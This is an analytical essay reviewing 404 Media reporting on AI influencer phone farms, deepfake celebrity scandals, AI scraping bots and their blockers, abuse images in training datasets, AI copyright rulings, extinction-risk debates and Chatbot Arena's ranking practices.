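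In December 2025 Maiberg reported in *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* that a hacker had broken into this system. The hacker told Doublespeed about the weakness on 31 October but still had access when the article appeared. He could control about 1,100 phones. To prove it, he switched on one phone's camera, which seemed to show a rack of other phones.

He also gave Maiberg a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. 404 Media reviewed them and found about 200 actively promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads. The rest may have been warming up before promoting products. An account called Chloe Davis posted almost 200 slideshows of an AI-generated middle-aged woman discussing her aches and pains, each ending with a picture of someone using a Vibit massage roller. Another account belonged to a supposed UCLA student who called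 the supplements industry a scam while promoting a moringa supplement from Rosabella. The label on her bottle was filled with AI-generated gibberish.

Neither Vibit nor Rosabella replied to Maiberg, so it is unclear how much they knew about the accounts. The list also doesn't show how many people watched the posts or bought anything, and its 400 accounts are far fewer than the "thousands" mentioned on Doublespeed's website. But the list is strong evidence of what Doublespeed did with the accounts it had. Fake recommendations may also work better on TikTok than elsewhere. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American teenagers why they use TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat, TikTok stood out for product reviews.

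Doublespeed and a16z didn't respond to Maiberg. TikTok told him that creators must label realistic AI-generated scenes and people, then added labels to the accounts he had flagged. Viewers could now learn from the label that Chloe Davis wasn't real, but not that her posts were advertisements. TikTok had a commercial reason to do more, since a company that pays Doublespeed for publicity isn't buying that publicity from TikTok.

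Doublespeed had said it would expand to Instagram, Reddit and X. Reddit told Maiberg in October that the service would break its rules. Meta, which has Marc Andreessen on its board, didn't respond.

Doublespeed stayed in business despite the labels. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reported that a hacker had got into one of the company's systems and tried to make its TikTok accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist". Penligent's *Inside the AI Phone Farm, What the Doublespeed Hack Exposed* dates that story to April 2026.

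### Fake affairs with celebrities on Instagram

Fake influencer accounts on Instagram usually make money by selling images of the influencer herself. In 2024, Maiberg and Koebler reported on people who took videos from real models and adult performers, replaced the faces with AI-generated ones, and linked the accounts to sites where they could charge for nudes. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, produced with support from Wired, found hundreds of such influencers. As the market filled up, operators looked for ways to stand out. Maiberg found one network that altered stolen videos so that the women appeared to have Down syndrome. 404 Media's *People Are Using AI to Create Influencers With Down Syndrome* connected the accounts by their shared biographies and videos, and by the payment pages that some of them had in common.

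By January 2026, fake sex scandals with celebrities had become popular among AI influencers. 404 Media's *Instagram AI Influencers Are Defaming Celebrities With Sex Scandals* described a formula that had appeared around December. A video opened with a selfie of the influencer and a celebrity under the words "How it started", then cut to the two of them sweaty and dishevelled in bed. The basketball player LeBron James was a frequent target. One video with the streamer iShowSpeed had 14.5 million views, and another with the fighter Jon Jones had 7.7 million. Shortly after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an AI influencer's account showed her in bed with him.

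Most of the cases in Maiberg's deepfake reporting involve sexual images of women. Here many of the celebrities were men, and the operators used them to attract customers for sexual images of invented women. Viewers who opened an influencer's profile found a link to Fanvue, an OnlyFans rival that allows AI-generated performers, where they could pay for nude pictures and videos.

Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* independently found half a dozen such accounts, with about a million followers between them. All but one had a Fanvue profile. The most successful post it described, with more than 3.2 million likes, showed an influencer at the gym with the wrestler John Cena. The post wasn't sexual, so a famous face seems to have been enough to attract attention.

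Maiberg noted that celebrities can defend themselves better than adult performers. In 2025, James sent a legal demand to a company making AI videos of him. Women with no public profile have now gone to court. *Women sue the men who used their Instagram feeds* (Ars Technica, 2026) reported on a case in which one plaintiff, a personal assistant in Arizona, had used Instagram mainly to share her life with friends.

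### Why recommendation systems reward volume

A later Maiberg story shows that a fake influencer can make money even if few followers pay. 404 Media's *Two Heads, Three Boobs* examined an Instagram account that pretended to belong to attractive conjoined twins. It gained more than 260,000 followers in six weeks and sent them to a paid Telegram channel, which had 225 subscribers, fewer than one for every thousand followers. Maiberg estimated the channel's income at $2,652.75 or more, based on the $11.79 price of the smallest package of Telegram's currency that would cover the joining fee. The operator would have kept less if Telegram took a share, but the account cost very little to run.

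It was also a new account, which matters because a recommendation system can show a post to people who have never heard of its author, and then to more people if those viewers react. An unknown operator therefore gets a new chance with every post. Suppose one post in 200 becomes a hit. Someone who makes two videos a week would wait almost two years for one, on average. A real creator couldn't work hard enough to match an operator with 200 accounts that each post once a day. That operator would average a hit a day, although about a third of days would bring none.

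Operators also learn what people want by posting in bulk. Dexter Thomas, who made a video about fake footage of the Los Angeles fires, contacted the person behind some of the footage and learned that they were Russian and didn't live in the city. In 404 Media's live discussion *How AI Is Destroying the Internet* (2026), he said this person turned to Gaza as a subject when interest in the fires faded, then to cute animals when the Gaza video flopped.

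Maiberg calls the current winning strategy the "AI babe meta", using the gaming term "meta" for the most effective way to play. He says it keeps getting stranger because AI can produce any image that someone can describe, and because social media has always rewarded shocking material. The second reason explains the celebrities and the conjoined twins well, since viewers have little reason to stop scrolling for another attractive woman in a bikini when hundreds of accounts already show one.

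Political accounts use the same method. The New York Times found at least 304 TikTok accounts since January 2026 that used AI influencers to promote Trump before the midterm elections, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*. Some posts had more than half a million views, and Trump shared one of the influencers' videos.

### What the labelling rules achieved

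Instagram also requires AI influencers to disclose that they are AI-generated, but the accounts Maiberg examined mostly ignored the rule. An influencer with three breasts had more than 844,000 followers and no disclosure in her Instagram biography, though her Fanvue page identified her as AI-generated. Maiberg reported that the accounts in the celebrity scandals also disclosed this on Fanvue, but Indicator found that operators appeared to word their Fanvue biographies to partly hide the use of AI.

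Meta didn't answer Maiberg's questions about the celebrity videos. It removed some of the ones he had flagged, as it had with nudify ads, but such removals do little to stop a practice that depends on producing more videos.

Detection is sometimes difficult. PolitiFact's *Social media accounts use AI-generated audio* asked experts to examine five misleading TikTok videos in 2024, and one expert's software identified four as synthetic but gave an inconclusive result for the fifth. The bedroom videos should have been easier to detect because many used the same few audio clips, and Instagram lets anyone browse all the videos that share a clip. Maiberg found dozens of copies that way, and Meta could have done the same.

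But a label might not deter viewers. Thomas saw people learn that the fire rescue videos were fake and reply that something similar must be happening somewhere. If viewers care mainly about how a video makes them feel, platforms would have to label undisclosed fakes and also stop recommending or paying for them.

### A16z's argument that social media isn't getting worse

Around the end of August 2026, a16z published an essay against the idea of "enshittification" by Ruby Thelot, who teaches at New York University. The writer Cory Doctorow coined the word in 2022 to describe how a platform first treats its users well, then favours business customers at their expense, and finally exploits both groups for its shareholders once they find it hard to leave. L'ADN's *L'enshittification serait un mythe pour les millennials aigris, d'après a16Z* quoted the essay's opening: "There is no such thing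 as enshittification. It is merely platform narcissism."

He meant that people who enjoyed Facebook when they were young expect it to keep suiting them, but platforms now serve younger people and people in other countries, who get something from them that older Western users don't understand. He also thought complaining gives those older users an excuse to stay. As evidence, he said more people use Instagram each year, spend longer on it and report greater satisfaction. Net.wars' *Network lock-in* quotes his conclusion that there was "no decrease in overall satisfaction, stated or revealed".

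Maiberg replied the next day in 404 Media's *A16z Says You Actually Love Social Media, Enshittification Isn’t Real*. He accepted that the platforms had more users and larger profits than ever, and agreed that people should log off more. He was right not to rely on Meta's first reported fall in users, a loss of 20 million. L'ADN explained that most of the fall came from internet disruptions in Iran and restrictions on WhatsApp in Russia.

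Maiberg objected mainly to Thelot's satisfaction data, which came from the American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), a private company that surveys consumers. ACSI (2026) gave social media 75 out of 100, the industry's highest score since it joined the index in 2010. Maiberg pointed out that the survey covers things like loading speed, app reliability and the relevance of ads. He agreed that Instagram loads quickly, but said this had nothing to do with why people dislike it.

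This criticism is only partly right, because the overall score isn't just an average of those ratings. ACSI's *Subscription TV Hits Record High While Video Streaming and Sports Betting Slip* (2026) reported that satisfaction with video streaming and online betting fell even though customers rated the content, performance and apps more highly. The social media score is therefore some evidence of whether people are satisfied, but not of whether they think the product is good for them.

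The scores for individual platforms support Thelot less than the average does. ACSI found that Instagram's score rose 9 per cent to 73 in 2023 and reached 76 in 2024. It was still 76 in 2025 and 2026, according to ACSI's *Social Media*, so satisfaction stopped rising while AI influencers were spreading there. TikTok slipped from 78 to 76 between 2024 and 2026. Facebook's scores are harder for the critics to explain, since they climbed from 66 in 2023 to 72 in 2026 despite the platform's reputation for AI slop. Some of that rise could come from unhappy users leaving, because ACSI surveys only current customers.

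Maiberg cited several polls in reply. In August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos found that three in five Americans wanted stronger oversight of social media companies, 52 per cent said they spent too much time on social media, and 35 per cent said it stressed them out. A Pew poll in July found that six in ten supported a ban for children under 16. These results show widespread concern, but someone can enjoy their own feed and still think social media harms society. None of the polls he described measured enshittification, that is, whether the platforms had become worse.

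The 52 per cent figure is the strongest evidence against Thelot's argument. He treats the time people spend on Instagram as a sign that they value it, but many people regret some of that time. An essay quoted in Slashdot's *What Happens After the Death of Social Media?* also reported that Instagram's average interaction rate had fallen by 24 per cent in a year. The fall may partly reflect the many new posts competing for the same attention, but it suggests that people can spend longer on Instagram without having more contact with others.

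A16z had an interest in publishing this defence because it backs consumer apps and Doublespeed, which made money by filling TikTok with fake people. Maiberg called the essay "propaganda". A16z's interests are a good reason to check Thelot's figures, but the figures may still be right.

The better reply is that people may stay because leaving is hard. Wendy Grossman, who writes net.wars, compared Instagram with Clapham Junction, a busy London railway station that people pass through because their trains go there. She cited research from the University of New South Wales which found that platforms can keep people because they would lose contacts or business by leaving. Maiberg gave the examples of job seekers who need LinkedIn and parents whose school communicates through Facebook or WhatsApp. Thelot's usage figures don't distinguish these people from those who enjoy the apps. A survey could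 do so by asking users whether they would leave if everyone they know there left too.

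## Training data: scraping, its costs and abusive images in datasets

The companies whose models produce fake influencers and machine-written books get much of their training data by scraping websites. Maiberg has reported on the sites that scraping bots overload, and on the illegal images that end up in datasets because nobody looks at most of what the bots collect.

### What a scraping bot does to a small site

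A scraping bot opens a page, downloads everything on it, follows every link and does the same on each new page. Search engines have long used similar bots, which typically visit a site a few times a month and put little strain on it. Weinberg (2025) surveyed libraries, archives and museums for *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* and found that bots gathering AI training data tend to arrive in swarms. One institution estimated that a swarm came every day and lasted about three minutes.

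If a museum's website has 50,000 pages, each with a photograph in five sizes, copying all of it takes 300,000 requests. The server can easily handle them over a month, at about one every nine seconds. But if they all arrive within three minutes, the server receives nearly 1,700 a second and the site goes down.

Bots also request the pages that are most expensive to serve. Human readers mostly open the same popular pages, so a large site keeps copies of those ready to serve cheaply. Bots request everything, including pages nobody has opened in years, which the site has to fetch from its main data centre. Wikimedia concluded that bots were responsible for 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. At the University of North Carolina's libraries, people made about 15 searches containing "Finnish" and "music" in November 2024, but there were 11,329 on 4 December alone.

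Website owners can ask bots to stay away from certain pages by listing them in a small text file called robots.txt, but the file can't stop a bot that ignores it or never reads it. The standard, RFC Editor's *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, describes rules that crawlers are "requested to honor" and adds that they "are not a form of access authorization". The system worked well enough for search engines, which had a long-term interest in staying on good terms with the sites they listed, but a company that needs to copy a site only once has much less reason to follow the rules.

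Blocking a bot by name doesn't work well either, because bots supply their own names and can give false ones. Some swarms of bots use hundreds of thousands of internet addresses, each making a few requests that look harmless on their own.

### The survey of libraries, archives and museums

Maiberg reported on the survey on 17 June 2025, the day it came out, in 404 Media's *AI Scraping Bots Are Breaking Open Libraries, Archives, and Museums*. The survey's author, Michael Weinberg, runs a law and policy centre at New York University and co-directs the GLAM-E Lab, which helps cultural institutions open their collections to the public. He said he was "confident in saying that this problem is widespread", according to an extract in infoDOCKET's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* (2025).

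In April, the lab sent a short questionnaire to mailing lists for people who run online collections. It got 43 replies, from Europe, North America and Oceania, and followed up with 17 interviews. Traffic had recently risen at 39 of the institutions. Of those, 27 attributed the increase at least partly to bots, seven thought bots might be the cause, three didn't, and two couldn't measure it.

Many institutions had no warning because popular analytics programs leave bots out of their counts. The first sign was often an email from a user who couldn't open the site. Others had mistaken bots for a growing audience. One institution counted a million visits in March 2025 and cut the figure to 125,000 after filtering out suspected bots. A company that hosts collections for others had raised its fees by 10 per cent to cover the extra traffic.

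Weinberg acknowledges that institutions with a bot problem were more likely to answer the survey, so 27 out of 43 should not be read as the share of all museums affected. He also calls working out where traffic comes from "more art than science". The questionnaire's title and introduction made clear that it was about AI, but the question itself asked only whether institutions blamed "bot traffic". Some of the 27 may have been describing search engines or other bots, which several of them also complained about.

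The Confederation of Open Access Repositories, whose members store academic papers, published a survey two weeks before Weinberg's, so 404 Media was not quite right to call Weinberg's "the first attempt at measuring the problem". The confederation also found that bots regularly disrupted its members' sites, which makes Weinberg's main finding more believable.

His report doesn't name the institutions, but at least one case is public. According to *When AI Data Scraping Causes Problems for Digitized Archives*, on the history blog linttrapofhistory, that same summer bots swamped the Hagley Library's digital archives, which cover the history of business and technology.

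### Blocks, puzzles and endless mazes

Of the 43 institutions, 32 were trying to keep bots out. Some blocked all visitors, including people, from Singapore, Hong Kong or Brazil. Many paid for a filtering service such as Cloudflare, which several found effective, though one collection's filter mistakenly blocked a school and the staff couldn't unblock it. Another collection paid Amazon for protection against bots running on Amazon's own servers. A login page would probably stop more bots, and 404 Media began asking its readers for an email address in 2024 partly for that purpose. But museums exist to show their collections to anybody, and most were reluctant to require a login.

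In July 2025 Maiberg wrote about a free alternative called Anubis in 404 Media's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*. Its developer, Xe Iaso, released it that January after scrapers brought down the server where she kept her code. People had since downloaded it nearly 200,000 times, and its users included UNESCO and the video software project FFmpeg. Iaso calls it an "uncaptcha", according to a Slashdot post with the same title. It has visitors' browsers solve a small mathematical puzzle before the page opens, instead of making the visitors pick out traffic lights.

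The puzzle takes a reader's computer a moment to solve. A swarm needs more computing time in total, but perhaps not much more. If the puzzle takes one second and a swarm has to solve it once from each of 200,000 addresses, the total is about 56 hours of computing, which a large AI company could easily afford. Anubis probably works mainly because many scrapers don't run a page's code, and it will work less well if they start to.

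Other developers have tried to waste the bots' time. In January 2025 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots* described Nepenthes, a program that generates pages whose links lead only to more generated pages, so a bot that follows every link never gets out. Critics pointed out that a bot can escape if its owner limits how many links deep it goes. The program's pseudonymous developer replied that he had logged millions of requests from bots without such a limit, including Google's. A museum should therefore be careful with Nepenthes, since it wants Google to find its real pages.

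Cloudflare offers its customers a similar defence, AI Labyrinth, which sends unwanted bots to AI-generated decoy pages, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Scraping the Web?*. The decoys also help Cloudflare identify the bots, since a person has little reason to browse them.

### Reddit closes its site to everyone but Google

Large sites can sell access instead. In February 2024, Google announced that it would pay to train its AI models on Reddit's posts, in a deal reportedly worth about $60 million, according to 9to5Google. Around 25 June, Reddit changed its robots.txt file to tell all bots to stay off the entire site. In *Google is the only search engine that works on Reddit now*, Willison (2024) found that one of Google's testing tools appeared to receive a different file.

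A month later, Maiberg reported the result in 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now*. Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines that didn't rely on Google still showed older Reddit posts, but none from the past week. Kagi, a paid search engine, still worked because it buys part of its index from Google. Colin Hayhurst, who runs the small British search engine Mojeek, said Reddit was "killing everything for search but Google". He had emailed Reddit when it blocked Mojeek in early June and had received no reply.

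Reddit and Google didn't respond before the story appeared. Its first version said the exclusion appeared to result from the AI deal, but the current version says only that it came after Reddit had locked out scrapers. Reddit then told The Verge that the change had nothing to do with the Google deal. It said it had been talking to several search engines, some of which wouldn't make enforceable promises about using Reddit's content for AI.

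The softer wording is safer because nobody has published the contract. But Reddit's answer doesn't really separate search from AI. Reddit said it was withholding search access until it had terms on AI, and Google had already agreed to such terms. The new robots.txt file shut out any search engine that obeyed it. A scraper that ignored it would have lost nothing unless Reddit blocked it by other means, so this part of the policy mostly hurt companies that followed the rules.

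### The pledge to keep abusive images out of training data

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset contained billions of images, too many to check by hand. The researchers had compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of abuse images already identified by child protection groups. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of the suspected images, according to 404 Media coverage that appears to be by Samantha Cole. LAION, the group behind the dataset, took it offline.

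In April 2024 a group of companies that included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Civitai pledged to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of their training data and to report any they found. The child-safety group Thorn organised the pledge. Maiberg wrote in his headline that the companies had promised to "try to do something" about CSAM that they were enabling. His sarcasm was fair in one respect, since the pledge was voluntary and the signatories would mostly check their own compliance. The pledge also covered only their own products, so no signatory was responsible for the volunteer-made datasets that smaller developers and academics train on.

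One of these was NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures used to train software to recognise nudity. From June 2019, anyone could download it from Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for researchers. Maiberg (2025) reported on 24 October, in *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images*, that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found child sexual abuse material in it. The centre reported nearly 680 known or suspected abusive or harmful images of minors in its announcement, *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*. More than 120 showed victims whom the centre knew or the authorities had identified. The centre searched only for material it already knew about, so the true number may be higher.

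That is about one picture in a thousand. A researcher who checked 100 at random would have had roughly a 9 per cent chance of finding one, and might not have realised that the person in it was under 18. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet, or used software trained on it. Of the 50 that the centre checked, 13 had used the pictures themselves.

### Mark Russo's Google accounts

Mark Russo, an independent developer, provided the tip that led to this discovery. He contacted Maiberg after the October story, and Maiberg reported Russo's account that December in 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

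Russo was building an app that detects sexual pictures on the user's own device, so that nobody has to upload them. To test it, he unpacked NudeNet into his Google Drive. Google's software found abusive images there, and on 31 July 2025 he lost every service connected to his account, including 14 years of email, the systems that ran his apps and the advertising that paid for them. He appealed the same day and explained where the pictures had come from. Google rejected that appeal and a second one.

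Meanwhile, he reported the dataset to the Canadian centre and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The Canadian centre investigated, and Academic Torrents removed the files. 404 Media did not know of any other developer whom Google had banned for using NudeNet, or of anyone else whose report had led to an investigation.

Google reviewed the account again after Maiberg asked about it, and restored it. A spokesperson said the original review "should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". Russo had by then been locked out for about four months. Google had twice rejected the same explanation from Russo himself, which makes the reversal one of the clearest effects of Maiberg's AI reporting.

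Google was right to scan for these images and act on them, and it can't simply believe everyone who claims to be a researcher. But Russo had named a public dataset that a reviewer could have looked up in minutes, and by the autumn the Canadian centre had publicly confirmed what he said. The pledge depends on people noticing abusive images in huge datasets, and Russo, who did notice, lost his livelihood for months. Other developers who find such an image now have a reason to delete the dataset and tell nobody.

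The centre recommends that anyone who distributes or uses a training dataset first make sure it contains no CSAM. Russo has objected online that independent developers can't get the tools for that. Child protection groups have good reason to restrict their lists of image fingerprints, since an abuser could use them to test which pictures would escape detection. The simplest answer would be for sites like Academic Torrents to have such a group check a large image dataset before offering it for download.

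### The argument for copying without permission

AI companies defend scraping mainly as fair use, the US copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. They argue that a model learns patterns from millions of works and uses those patterns to write something new, which is quite a different purpose from the original author's. OpenAI has told a court that training is among the most transformative uses many people will see in their lifetimes, according to Boursorama's *Des députés démocrates examinent le dossier*, a French version of a Reuters report.

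They can also argue that a rule against copying without permission could harm public access, because it could stop the bulk copying of the web done by search engines, the Internet Archive and academics. Three months after Weinberg's survey came out, library associations, the EFF and the Internet Archive jointly supported an AI developer in a copyright appeal (Library Copyright Alliance, *Thomson Reuters and West v. Ross Amicus Brief*, 2025). Libraries can consistently believe that copying should be lawful and still object to bots that knock their sites offline.

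### What the courts decided in 2025 and 2026

Judges weigh four factors when deciding whether a use is fair: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Two federal judges in California applied these factors to language models in June 2025 and ruled for the AI companies, for different reasons.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use but keeping a library of pirated copies wasn't, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026). Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a work before fees, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

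In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled against 13 authors because they had no meaningful evidence that Meta's models would flood the market for their books. He added that other authors might well win with better evidence, and that companies would generally need to pay. Such evidence might resemble the imitation biographies and summaries Maiberg found on Amazon and Hoopla, but an author would also have to show that these books reduced her sales.

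The first appeals court to rule reached the opposite conclusion. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on material made from headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for its Westlaw database. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this wasn't fair use. ROSS was building a direct competitor and could have trained on the judges' opinions themselves, which are free, according to the National Law Review's *Headnote to Self* (2026). The court limited its decision by noting that ROSS's tool, unlike a chatbot, only found existing passages and couldn't write new ones.

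The rulings conflict over whether lost licence fees count as harm. The Third Circuit held that they do, because a market for selling headnotes as training data was developing. Both California judges had refused to count them. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains that Chhabria found the argument circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles her to charge one, which is what the court must decide. The objection is logically sound, but it gets harder to maintain as more companies pay. Google's deal with Reddit shows that at least one AI company will pay millions for text that others scrape for free.

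In the largest test case, The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of training on their articles without permission. They claim rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to rule, without a trial, that training on news is fair use. The Justice Department supported OpenAI. Twelve Democrats in Congress later demanded to know why the department hadn't consulted the Copyright Office, which had concluded in 2025 that some training is fair use and some isn't. The publishers replied that the technology companies want to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. Stein hadn't ruled by 5 November.

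In December 2025 Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI's bot had ignored its robots.txt files and so broken a digital lock, which American copyright law forbids. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to "keep off the grass". The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* that the ruling covers only that law, and doesn't settle whether a bot that ignores the file is trespassing on somebody's server or breaking the law on computer misuse.

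OpenAI uses the same kind of request differently in the newspapers' case. It argues that sites which didn't opt out gave ChatGPT an implied licence to read their live pages. The two positions are compatible, since a request can show what an owner wants without blocking access. But if a site gives permission by not opting out, then opting out in writing should count as a refusal. Alsup approved of training on books that Anthropic had acquired lawfully. A page copied against its owner's written request is neither bought nor pirated, and no court has decided whether it counts as lawfully acquired.

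Even a complete victory for the publishers would do little for a museum whose site keeps crashing, because much of what museums put online is out of copyright or free for anyone to reuse. Weinberg found no sign that bots treated open collections differently from restricted ones. Copyright also wouldn't help most of the women whose photographs Civitai's users trained models on, since it normally belongs to the photographer. Trespass law better fits the museum's complaint, which is about server load, but few of the people Weinberg interviewed expected any law to solve the problem. He put more hope in a new version of robots.txt that AI companies would agree to obey, perhaps in return for better access. Wikimedia already sells companies a separate, reliable feed of its data, which spares its website some of the traffic.

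## What Maiberg says about the AI industry and extinction risk

Some people inside AI companies fear that AI could kill everybody. They call this an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Maiberg has reported on people who study the danger and on executives who invoke it. His own criticism of the industry is about what its products already do and who profits from them, and it doesn't settle whether AI could cause extinction.

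### His complaint about the companies

After the Taylor Swift images spread in January 2024, Maiberg blamed investors who oppose regulation and predicted that public anger would force AI companies to change. In 2026, for 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*, developers told him that AI's output was often flawed, and that finding and fixing its mistakes could take longer than doing the job without it. Some felt they were losing their skills. A designer whose employer wanted staff to use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, for broad changes to its code said, "There's no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure."

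In the same story, Maiberg wrote more broadly that the claimed productivity gains hadn't led to better products and had mostly served to justify layoffs. The interviews are good evidence that some developers are frustrated, but they can't establish this broader claim. All the developers were anonymous, some because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, and those who are happy with AI have less reason to talk to a reporter. A proper test would compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't.

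In spring 2025 Maiberg reported that Google DeepMind was hiring a "Post-AGI" research scientist, according to his 404 Media author page. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. A later story covered the argument in a DeepMind paper that language models will never be conscious, which philosophers told 404 Media was sound but years old. Neither headline indicates how likely Maiberg thinks AGI is.

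Maiberg also shares a byline with 404 Media's other three founders on *How to Talk About AI Doom*, a staff post of 11 September 2026. Each founder writes a separate passage in these posts, so the title doesn't show Maiberg's own position. The same is true of a January 2026 post about stances on AI.

### Two events on 16 April 2024

The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, closed on 16 April 2024 after 19 years. Ough credits it with the concept of existential risk in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Maiberg reported the closure in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down*. According to the article's summary line, the institute and Bostrom had "taught the world to fear existential AI risks". This could be sceptical, since a fear that has to be taught may not be justified,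 or it could simply describe the institute's influence.

The institute attributed its closure to "administrative headwinds" within Oxford's philosophy faculty. According to The Decoder, Anders Sandberg, one of its researchers, said the university had blocked it from raising money and hiring staff, and that the faculty decided in 2023 not to renew expiring contracts. This is the institute's side of its dispute with the university. Whoever was right, a dispute over hiring isn't evidence against the institute's ideas about AI. Some of its offshoots, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, continued independently.

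On the same day, a Microsoft research team apologised for releasing the language model WizardLM 2 without required toxicity testing, which measures how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text. The team said it had "accidentally missed" the test because it hadn't released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process, Android Authority reported. Microsoft deleted the model within hours, but Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* that several people had already downloaded it and put it back online.

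OctoAI (formerly OctoML), which had dropped Civitai four months earlier, also hosted WizardLM 2. It labelled the model "experimental" and ran its own toxicity test. Microsoft had made WizardLM 2 by fine-tuning a model that was already public, so the mistake probably gave people few new abilities.

Even so, the case shows why a developer has to test a model before releasing the weights. Civitai could delete a model of a real woman but couldn't get back the copies, and Microsoft had the same problem with one of its products. People who worry about extinction make this argument about far more capable systems. A toxicity test wouldn't be enough for those, since a polite model might still be able to break into computers.

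### Amodei's case for chip controls, and DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivalled much more expensive American ones, and let anybody download the weights. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run of the model R1 was built on at about $5.6 million, which left out earlier research and the purchase of chips. Investors wondered whether AI companies needed so many chips, and Nvidia, which makes most of them, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. 404 Media called the episode "DeepSeek Mania".

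Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, responded in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He expected systems smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought making them would take millions of chips. If the United States stopped China from buying that many, he wrote, only America and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He feared China would otherwise use them to gain a military advantage. He argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls even more "existentially important".

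Under Maiberg's headline, 404 Media summarised Amodei's position as a choice between "all powerful American-owned AI" and "all powerful Chinese-owned AI". The joke points to a real gap in Amodei's essay, which took for granted that somebody would build such systems soon. He also had a commercial interest, since export controls would hold back a competitor. But the summary omits that he preferred American ownership because he didn't trust an authoritarian government with that much power. Readers can reject that reason, but it makes his argument about political systems as well as Anthropic's profits.

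Amodei's use of "existentially" was also confusing because his essay was mainly about the balance of power between countries. Somebody who expects AI to escape human control has little reason to care which country builds it first. Maiberg also reported on another result of this rivalry, a bill proposed by Senator Josh Hawley under which people who downloaded AI models from China could face up to 20 years in prison. By September 2026 Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down, a campaign that CSIS's *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'* discusses.

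### What the Microsoft study of critical thinking measured

In February 2025, Maiberg reported on a Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University study of AI and critical thinking. According to the headline, AI makes human cognition "atrophied and unprepared", and according to the summary line, people think less critically the more they use AI at work.

The researchers surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in their jobs at least once a week. They described 936 tasks they had done with it, and said whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort this took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from producing the work to checking it.

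The main result therefore concerns how much people trusted AI rather than how much they used it. The survey also questioned people only once, so it can't show that their abilities declined. Trust in AI may make workers careless, or people may put less thought into easy tasks and also find AI reliable at them. Participants also judged their own thinking, and someone who has stopped checking answers carefully may not notice.

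The phrase in the headline came from the paper's introduction, where the researchers summarised an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. She argued that if a machine does all the routine work, people get no practice and then can't cope when something unusual happens. This worry is sensible and matches what the developers later told Maiberg, but the researchers didn't test it, so his headline went further than the evidence.

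### A popular ranking of chatbots

His report on Chatbot Arena, published around the start of May 2025, stayed closer to its source. Visitors to the site see two unnamed models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53 per cent of their contests, and one rated 100 points higher should win about 64 per cent. AI companies advertise their positions in the ranking, so a small lead can be valuable.

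*The Leaderboard Illusion*, the paper behind Maiberg's story, examined about two million contests among 243 models. It found that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance typically moved each score by 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of the data from the site's users, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30 per cent. Companies can use that data to train their models to please the site's voters.

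Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They identified some of the unnamed models by asking the models who made them, which isn't always reliable. Chatbot Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis and said a company that submits fewer models than a rival isn't being treated unfairly. That doesn't address the statistical objection, because a company that submits more models and hides the bad scores still gets an inflated result.

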